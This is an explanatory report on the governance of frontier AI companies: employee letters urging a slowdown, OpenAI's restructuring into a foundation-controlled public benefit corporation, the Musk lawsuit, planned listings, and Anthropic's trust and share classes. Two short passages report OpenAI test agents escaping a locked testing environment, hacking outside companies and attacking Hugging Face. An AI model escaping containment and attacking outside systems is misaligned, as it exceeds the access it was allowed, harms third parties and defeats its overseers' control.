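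It was a much milder step than the 2023 letter. The signers asked the US government for the means to slow down if that became necessary, not for an immediate pause, and they did not threaten to quit. They were also a minority of the staff at companies that together employ many thousands of people.

There was good reason to go to the government, because even if the staff of one company could force it to stop, they might only help a competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company might accept a slowdown if its rivals did too, but would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

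The companies' leaders were already moving toward the letter's position. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on June 4, almost eight weeks before the letter. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies. In response to the letter, OpenAI said that the world might one day need to pace AI and that it hoped to help with work led by the US government (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). So the letter is weak evidence that employees can make a company do something its leaders don't want.

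Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees took a similar approach earlier in 2026, in a letter about the Pentagon's demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. They urged their leaders to "continue to refuse," according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. The employees may have made this easier by showing that many of the people who build AI would accept a slowdown, but the companies' own safety incidents and growing public concern could also explain the call. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios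 reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

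## OpenAI since 2024: attorneys general, a lawsuit and a new share structure

OpenAI's employees reversed the board's decision in 2023 because the company couldn't run without them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California later forced a bigger change, although they had nothing OpenAI needed to run its business. OpenAI's leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control of the company, and the attorneys general could go to court if a charity gave up something valuable for too little.

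### Why the attorneys general had a say

The nonprofit had the power to run OpenAI's business and a right to all profits above the investors' caps. Both were charitable assets, so the nonprofit's directors could use them only for its mission. The investors had no comparable control over the company.

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, that means "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere, according to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so it had to satisfy both officials.

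Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on October 9, 2024, after news of OpenAI's plans. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to study the deal, and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. The review took more than a year. Shareholders who wanted to challenge a deal would have to pay for such advisers themselves.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

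In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would hold a minority stake and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI said it wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." They think the need for funding was part of the reason, because SoftBank had made new funding conditional on OpenAI becoming a corporation without profit caps.

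The plan would have taken away the nonprofit's control and its claim on the largest profits. As of January 2025, the nonprofit was reportedly going to receive a new stake worth about $30 billion. That would have been about 19% of OpenAI at its latest valuation of $157 billion, or about 9% at the $340 billion valuation it was negotiating.

Critics could not block the plan themselves, so they appealed to the attorneys general. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. That month Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by a former employee and lawyers from two nonprofits, published *An Open Letter*, which asked both officials to stop the restructuring. The letter argued that building AGI was only one way for OpenAI to pursue its mission, and that the mission had to come first. Twelve former employees also filed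 a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

### Musk's bid

Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, but later fell out with its leaders and started xAI. On February 10, 2025, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Its board rejected the offer four days later.

Musk's bid made the conversion harder to defend. The attorneys general had to judge whether the charity would get a fair price, and he had offered more than three times the $30 billion under discussion. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Musk would have gained control of a competitor, while the $30 billion stake came without control. He also said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI dropped the conversion, so he may have cared more about stopping it than about buying anything.

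The bid may also have given OpenAI's directors a reason of their own to keep voting power in the nonprofit, since a board that picks its own successors and also appoints the company's directors is safe from any bidder. A week after the bid, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit and suggested that fending off a takeover was a possible motive, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out.

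### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The business would still become a public benefit corporation and end its profit caps.

There is good evidence that the attorneys general caused this reversal. Jennings's office says OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI told employees it had decided after talking with civic leaders and both officials' offices. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) repeated that the board had acted after talking to both attorneys general, though it accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions." OpenAI had reason to flatter the officials because it still needed their consent. But it gave up something it had publicly argued for, and they had the legal power to make it do so.

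The critics' contribution is less clear. Not For Private Gain objected in May that directors of the new corporation wouldn't have to put the mission first unless its charter said so. The final charter requires them to do so on safety and security issues. Jennings says she had focused on the mission's primacy from the start, so she might have demanded this anyway.

OpenAI later proposed to give the nonprofit a stake worth at least $100 billion. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reject the offer, arguing that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit since at least November 2023. The attorneys general accepted a revised deal. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after signing a memorandum of understanding with California and receiving a statement of no objection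 from Delaware.

### What each side got

The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is OpenAI Group PBC. The table is based on the comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | Until October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power | Ran the company | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the company's directors and has vetoes, including on safety |
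| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

Much of the increase from $30 billion to $130 billion came from OpenAI's valuation rising to $500 billion. But at that valuation even a 19% stake would have been worth only $95 billion, so at least $35 billion of the increase came from the nonprofit getting a larger share of the company.

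Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this made up for the lost profits above the caps, because OpenAI hasn't published the caps or the terms of the warrant. The warrant will give the Foundation more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed over caution. The old structure had a similar problem, though without a deadline, because the nonprofit got most of its money only if OpenAI became hugely profitable.

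Investors got the change they most wanted, the removal of the caps on their returns. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's right to choose the directors and required safety decisions to be based only on the mission.

### The Class N shares

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds any, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its 26% economic interest is in ordinary shares. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) points out that the Foundation could sell all of those shares and still choose the board. Neither Alphabet's founders nor Musk at SpaceX could sell their entire economic interest and keep that power.

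If the Foundation did sell, other shareholders would bear the full loss from any decision that reduced the company's value. Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about controllers with small stakes would then apply in its most extreme form. But the Foundation can't legally take private benefits as a founder might, so the main risk to investors is that it gives up profits for its mission, or manages the company badly.

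The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its public purpose or its governance guidelines
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create new stock that votes on directors, with an exception for Class B shares, such as those issued in acquisitions
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The other shareholders can interfere only by removing directors. According to Fried and Reiter, this takes two-thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring was completed, Microsoft owned 27% of the company, and employees and other investors owned 47%. If each share has one vote, removal takes 49.3% of all shares. Microsoft could therefore block any attempt, and with its support the organizers would need slightly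 less than half of the shares held by employees and other investors.

Not For Private Gain instead reads the rule as counting the Foundation's ordinary shares in the total. On that reading, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove anyone over the Foundation's objection. Either way, the Foundation can fill the vacancy with someone who holds the same views. Fried and Reiter therefore think the power has "little bite," though investors could use it to embarrass a director or push for a compromise.

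The Foundation's board could give away its control by surrendering the Class N shares or approving a charter change. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. The attorney general can't veto these changes, but the notice gives him time to go to court. OpenAI must also give notice before it moves either headquarters out of California, which could weaken the state's authority over it. Only California and OpenAI can end the agreement, and they can do so together without anyone else's consent.

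### Duties and the safety committee

Directors of the Foundation owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. Directors of the company normally have the same balancing duty as directors of any public benefit corporation. On safety and security, however, under the charter they "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The charter also protects them from liability for following this rule.

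If a two-month delay for more safety tests cost OpenAI $3 billion in sales, a shareholder couldn't win a suit by showing that the delay was a bad bargain, because the directors wouldn't have been allowed to weigh the lost sales. According to Bracy, though, the charter doesn't define "safety and security." Under the memorandum with California, the term includes every action of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise safety and security issues, so the rule could cover a large part of the business. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not clearly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission may also conflict.

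The Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can demand safety measures and stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. A contract must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI hasn't published this contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell exactly which actions need its approval.

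The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive all the information its directors get. These rights don't help if managers fail to tell the directors about a problem.

Some critics fear that people with these powers will use them too much. Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let a self-appointing group of directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that the company wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they objected to some of its sales. This led to boycotts of Unilever and hurt its investors. Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

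Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, since he came back and several safety-minded researchers later left. Their warning is fair, but they have only two cases, and an ordinary company's board might also have fired a chief executive it didn't trust. OpenAI's investors also ended up much richer, although they could have lost everything.

### Has the Foundation ever overruled management?

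In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the safety committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". It had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

Kolter's account of the delays is the best public evidence that the committee has real influence, since a delay can cost OpenAI money. But it doesn't show what would happen if managers refused. Kolter also didn't say which models he meant or when the committee asked. The committee already had these powers under the old structure, so the delays may predate the restructuring. The Foundation is not publicly known to have removed a director of the company or overruled managers who resisted.

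In the summer of 2026, agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. After the attack, OpenAI took another week to realize its own models were responsible.

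It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about these warning signs. OpenAI said afterward that the committee would oversee the investigation. A few part-time directors can't watch every test at a company with thousands of employees, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but these models did their damage before OpenAI released them.

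Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety," and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI doesn't take the Foundation's oversight seriously. That may be too harsh, because Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers. But his answer suggests he doesn't see the Foundation as an independent check with its own experts.

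### Two boards with mostly the same members

The agreement with California required that within a year a second director join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this deadline on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. According to critics in *OpenAI Report Card*, two of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit only on its board, and the other nine also sit on the company's board.

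OpenAI says the overlap lets "the mission, long-term incentives, and commercial success advance together" and avoids "fragmented governance." This argument has some merit, because directors of a separate charity might know too little about the company to supervise it, or might fight its board over every decision. The directors who fired Altman in 2023 also ran both the nonprofit and the company, and they still acted against management.

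But those directors had one overriding duty, to the mission, while the nine shared directors now have two sets of duties. The Foundation can remove the company's directors, but the shared directors can use that power only against themselves or each other. If all eleven vote, Kolter and Christiano need the votes of four of the other nine for a majority. OpenAI must train the shared directors every year on their separate duties, which may help them notice a conflict but won't give them a reason to remove themselves.

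OpenAI's suggestion that AI developers give the US government a 5% stake shows how the two roles could clash. The company didn't say whose shares it would use. If it issued new shares, every existing shareholder's stake would shrink by the same proportion. If the Foundation gave up its own shares, it would lose about a fifth of its stake and Microsoft would lose nothing. The nine directors who sit on both boards would have to choose between the charity and the company's other shareholders.

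Outside business interests add to the doubts about the directors' independence. The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, but the board decides who counts as independent. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are large OpenAI customers. Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own stock in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

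These ties make it less likely that a director would support an expensive delay, though they don't prove that anyone has put profit ahead of safety. Officials have started to look into some of them. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the Foundation has kept almost the same control it had before 2025. Not For Private Gain calls the change a "significant downgrade." Their disagreement is partly about what control means. The same people still run the Foundation and the company, so in that sense little has changed. But they now have to put the mission first only on safety and security, and future company directors might not sit on the Foundation's board.

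If the Foundation doesn't use its powers, the attorneys general can still intervene. They could go to court if the Foundation's directors kept people on the company's board who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The California attorney general's office confirmed in 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, and later announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Critics can send the office evidence, but the petitioners of 2025 can't enforce the agreement themselves.

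### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose without the attorneys general. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He claimed Altman and Brockman had taken his donations on the promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, then used it to enrich themselves and Microsoft. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust and profiting unjustly from his gifts, and Microsoft of helping them.

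Musk's right to sue was in doubt from the beginning because he was only a donor. A donor has a better chance if they gave the money for a specific purpose, so Musk relied on emails and conversations from OpenAI's early years to show that he had. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on, because she thought the evidence that his donations had created a trust was evenly balanced. She later rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk couldn't sue because he had donated through intermediary funds, and sent the case to trial.

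In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, and Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI therefore won without a decision on whether its leaders had broken a promise to keep it a charity. The attorneys general could still raise related questions, because Musk's delay doesn't count against them.

Musk's interests also differed from the public's. If the court had undone the restructuring, OpenAI would have found it harder to raise money, and xAI would have had a weaker competitor. An attorney general has political interests but doesn't own a rival company.

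The lawsuit still produced evidence that critics have since used to press the SEC and the attorneys general for closer supervision. Kolter's testimony about delays came from the trial, as did many details about Altman's investments. A court filing valued his investments in companies that had dealt with OpenAI at more than $2 billion.

### The planned listing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential filing lets the SEC review a draft before the public sees it. The company was then valued at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI hadn't decided when to list.

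In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Brockman said in November that the company would be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first half of that year but doesn't name its source.

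Investors may have some leverage over the terms. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI had hoped in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but too few investors were interested. It now wants up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors may have objected only to the price, and there is no sign that they asked for more votes or for the Foundation to have fewer powers.

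A listing would give minority shareholders a market for their shares and much more information. OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts, explain the Foundation's powers and describe its important contracts, perhaps including the one with the safety committee. Bracy and her coalition of more than 50 organizations want the SEC to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses these risks. They say OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take public a company it controls.

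A listing would also make it much easier to sue over the balance between profit and the public benefit. Before a listing, shareholders need a 2% stake to sue, which would cost $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Afterward, $2 million of stock would be enough, so a small pension fund could bring a suit, though few of these suits would succeed.

New shareholders would have little say over who runs OpenAI. Unless OpenAI changes its charter before the listing, the Foundation will still choose every director, and investors will be able to remove only some of them. The company might qualify for the stock exchange's exemptions for controlled companies, but its agreement with California still requires a majority of independent directors and three fully independent committees.

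Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. The agreements with both states have no exception for a listing, so OpenAI can't simply drop these terms to attract investors. If the Foundation agreed to weaken its Class N rights, it would have to notify California three weeks in advance, and Bonta's office would have to decide during one of the largest share sales ever whether to go to court.

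## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board and a founders' voting share

The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. At Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

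Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the public had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including extra shares the banks had an option to buy. These investors paid $93.5 billion for about 8% of the company, but they can't outvote the founders when the founders agree with each other.

### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023. Unlike most trusts, it serves a purpose rather than particular people. It shares that purpose with Anthropic, which as a public benefit corporation aims to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust owns a single share, called Class T, which earns no money and exists so that the trust can elect and remove directors.

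Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The first group included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who left the trust in 2024 to work for the US government and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

Four of the five seats had trustees in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
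- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of its prospectus before the sale, says that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees are weaker in AI safety than in the other three fields, and none of them made their name in it, whereas Christiano did. The trustees mostly judge people, and someone who has run a central bank or a large charity may be good at choosing directors. But they also need to know when a director is failing to ask the right questions about a dangerous model, which is harder without technical knowledge.

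### Four seats out of seven

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the directors within four years. Jay Kreps, a software executive, became the trust's first appointee to the board in 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, in early 2026. The trust's appointees became a majority, with four of the seven seats, on April 14, 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.

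The majority lasted only until May, when Kreps resigned. The trustees still hadn't replaced him on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This left three directors from the trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the shareholders' three directors could have prevailed over the trust's three.

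Nobody has reported that the board split this way. But the trustees did not fully use their most important power for at least four months, while Anthropic was preparing to go public and rewrite its share structure.

### The early criticism

The trustees' power had another limit from the start. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It didn't publish the trust agreement or say how large the majority had to be.

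There is a good argument for some kind of override, because the trustees choose their own successors and nobody could otherwise replace a group that had become incompetent or lost interest in the mission. But critics pointed out that the trust was supposed to restrain shareholders, and couldn't if they could easily cancel its powers. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the override required closer to 90% of the stock, which would make it hard to use for anything but an emergency, or closer to 60%, which might let a few large investors end the trust over a dispute about money.

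loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the agreement in October 2026. The charter, which was public, had no provision for overruling the trustees. It let Anthropic turn the Class T share into ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that the override had to be in the trust agreement. Another unpublished contract, a voting agreement to which the trust seemed to be a party, might also have limited whom the trustees could appoint.

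*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the SEC on October 26 as an exhibit to its first public prospectus. The critics had asked for this for years before the company sought to sell stock to the public.

### Five classes of stock

The prospectus also set out a new share structure.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
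|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | None |
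| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. OpenAI's Foundation has both a large stake and control of the board, whereas Anthropic gave the shares to the fund and control of the board to a separate trust.

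Class F is new. Before the listing, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was planning to give the founders extra votes to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. The next month, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' share, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors who disliked the idea had more leverage then than they would have later, because the company wanted their consent, but the founders still got the share.

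The number of votes that Class F carries changes with the number of Class A shares. If there are A Class A votes, Class F has

(0.501 / 0.499) × A

or about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote. When Anthropic sells a million new Class A shares, the founders automatically get slightly more than a million new votes. Page and Brin would lose their majority at Alphabet if they sold enough stock, and Zuckerberg needs non-voting shares to avoid being diluted. Anthropic's founders have neither problem.

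The founders can also give away almost all their stock. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to donate 80% of their equity. Together they own about 12.5% of the roughly 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the offering. That share count is the 13.09 billion reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), plus 302 million more that Anthropic sold when it enlarged the offering. If the founders keep their pledge, they will own 2.5% of the company and still have 50.1% of the votes.

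According to Lichtenberg, a founder can keep a say in the Class F vote after giving away as much as 98% of their shares. If all seven founders did this, they would together own 0.25% of the company. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, they would then gain from a decision that brought them $100 million in private benefits as long as it cost the company less than $40 billion. Founders who gave away that much money probably care less than most people about private benefits, but they would no longer have much of their own money at stake to deter them from decisions that hurt the company.

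Investors bought the stock anyway. Anthropic had expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but on November 18 it announced that it had raised the offering to 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). As with SpaceX, too few buyers objected to the terms to affect the sale.

### Who elects the directors

Until the listing, Anthropic's common shareholders elected two directors, the holders of voting preferred stock elected one, and the trust elected four. Venture capital firms usually buy preferred stock, so the seat that Razavi filled belonged to the investors. The new structure has no such seat. The trust elects the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board's authorized seats, and the Class A and Class F shareholders vote together to elect the rest. On a board of seven, the trust fills four seats and the founders fill three.

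Public shareholders can vote on the founders' three seats, but they can't decide who fills them unless the founders disagree. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Class A shareholders will usually have no influence on the result of a shareholder vote.

This table shows who can make the main decisions when the founders agree among themselves and every board seat has a director.

| Decision | Who can make it |
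|---|---|
| Elect four directors | The trust |
| Elect three directors | The founders |
| Dismiss the chief executive | A majority of the board, so the trust's four directors if they agree |
| Merge with another company or change the charter | The board proposes and the founders' votes approve |
| Pass an advisory shareholder proposal | The founders |

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic uses the exemption for such companies to put Daniela Amodei, a founder who also chairs the board, on the committee that nominates directors. The committee can't choose the directors the trust elects, but her seat gives the founders more early say over the other candidates than a committee of independent directors would have.

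### Three votes

Suppose first that every Class A holder except the founders votes against something the founders want. The founders would still win by at least 56.4% to 43.6%. Class F alone gives them 50.1% of the votes, and they also own 1.68 billion Class A shares. Even if every share in the company carried a vote, those shares would be 12.5% of Class A, or another 6.3% of all votes. The commonly quoted split of 50.1% to 49.9% understates the founders' margin because it counts their Class A shares on the other side.

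A shareholder proposal that has been voted on three or more times in five years needs 25% of the vote to return to the ballot. At SpaceX, shareholders other than Musk have only 17.6% of the votes, so a proposal he opposes can never reach that threshold. At Anthropic, a proposal the founders opposed could reach it with somewhat less than six in ten outside votes, if everyone voted. This gives campaigners at Anthropic an advantage, as long as the SEC keeps the rule that lets them file proposals.

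In the second case, the founders disagree. Class F votes as a block if a majority of the founders agree on how to use it. Otherwise, its votes generally follow the split among Class A votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). For example, if 60% of Class A votes favor a merger, 60% of Class F votes do too, and the merger gets 60% of the total. Since the founders' own Class A shares would also be divided, outside shareholders would probably decide the outcome.

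Class F votes have to follow someone's decision, because otherwise a disagreement would block any change that needs a majority of all outstanding votes. Class A has only 49.9% of those votes, so even its unanimous support wouldn't be enough.

Outside shareholders won't often get this chance. The seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, so a tie would require at least one to abstain, be absent or have left the group. They could also fail to reach a majority if they split three ways. A public campaign would therefore usually have to win over four founders rather than one or two.

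The third case is the end of Class F, which happens if the company that holds it has fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The last two founders would then have only the votes from their own shares. Their share of the total vote would depend on how many shares are Class N, which has no votes. Each row of the table assumes a different number of Class N shares and about 13.4 billion shares in total.

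| Class N shares | Votes of all seven founders | Votes of the last two | The last two, after giving away 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 13.6% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| 2 billion | 14.8% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 17.9% | 5.1% | 1.0% |

The first column of votes applies if founders who have left still own their shares and vote with the other two. The founders' percentages will fall as employees receive stock. Bot Mutiny counts about 2.8 billion shares that Anthropic may have to issue for staff options and stock awards. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei can also cast the votes of two charities that own Anthropic stock, because they gave him irrevocable proxies.

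So the founders could go from a guaranteed majority to less than 2% of the votes in 90 days. Until then, the group keeps its full voting share as members leave. If only three remain, any two of them would be a majority and could cast 50.1% of the votes. If those three included Dario and Daniela Amodei, the brother and sister could do so without anyone else's agreement.

Public shareholders still wouldn't control the board after Class F ended. The directors would get staggered three-year terms, as Meta's would if Zuckerberg lost his majority. The trust would still elect a majority of the directors, since Class T has no expiration date, and outside investors could elect at most three of the seven.

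### How founders and employees can overrule the trust

A charter change can't easily remove the trust's powers, because the board must propose it and, when all the seats are full, the trust has elected most of the directors. The override in the trust agreement is therefore a greater danger to the trustees.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees support them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Neither the founders nor public shareholders can do so alone. In 2023, critics worried that a large majority of shareholders, which would have included venture capital firms and other outside investors, might overrule the trust. That decision would now depend mainly on Anthropic's founders and employees.

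Anthropic's employees vote through Class E shares, which the company does not issue to the founders. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Employees who go to work for a competitor lose their Class E shares, so a rival can't gain influence over Anthropic by hiring its staff.

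The employees' vote looks like an answer to what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. OpenAI's staff had no votes, so they got Sam Altman back by threatening to leave together. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and most of the staff wanted him back, the founders and employees could overrule the trust by a vote, which is more orderly than threatening to destroy the company. But this also makes the trust weakest when it tries to restrain a popular chief executive, which is when outsiders most need it.

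The override also gives the final decision to people who, unlike the trustees, have a lot of money at stake. Each founder owns about $20 billion of stock at the offering price, and many employees own stock or options too. If the trustees wanted to stop a product worth billions to the company, the people who could overrule them would be among those with the most to lose. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, since they may still want more money to donate.

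Employees could also use their vote to protect the trust. If the founders wanted to drop a safety commitment and the trustees resisted, the founders would have to persuade the staff. OpenAI's employees had no such veto when the company disbanded its safety teams in 2024. The veto's value depends on how freely employees vote when their managers and chief executive favor one side.

The founders' rules also cover what happens if the Class T share leaves the trust. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change." KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, even if the new holder weren't committed to the mission. But a holder who could elect most of the directors could choose people who interpreted the purpose loosely, and someone would then have to go to court to enforce it.

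### Who can sue over the public benefit

Shareholders can sue over how Anthropic's directors balance profit against its public purpose if they own 2% of the stock or, now that the company is listed, $2 million worth if that is less.

At the offering price of $83, the calculation is

$2,000,000 / $83 = 24,096.4

so a shareholder needs 24,097 shares. By comparison, 2% of the company is about 268 million shares, worth $22 billion. Shareholders can combine their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would have enough. The number rises if the price falls, because the law looks at the value on the day the suit begins. At half the offering price, they would need 48,193 shares.

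The listing made the stake needed to bring such a suit almost 10,000 times cheaper. While Anthropic was private, only the 2% test applied, and a stake of that size cost $19.3 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's terms are also far less restrictive than those of SpaceX, which requires a stake worth more than $50 billion for any derivative suit.

Most of the people the public purpose is supposed to help still can't sue to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings to a criminal using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, might have a claim for their own loss, but they couldn't ask a court to make the directors weigh the public's interests differently. The trust couldn't either, because its one Class T share has no economic value and is a tiny fraction of 1% of the stock. The trustees would have to replace the directors instead.

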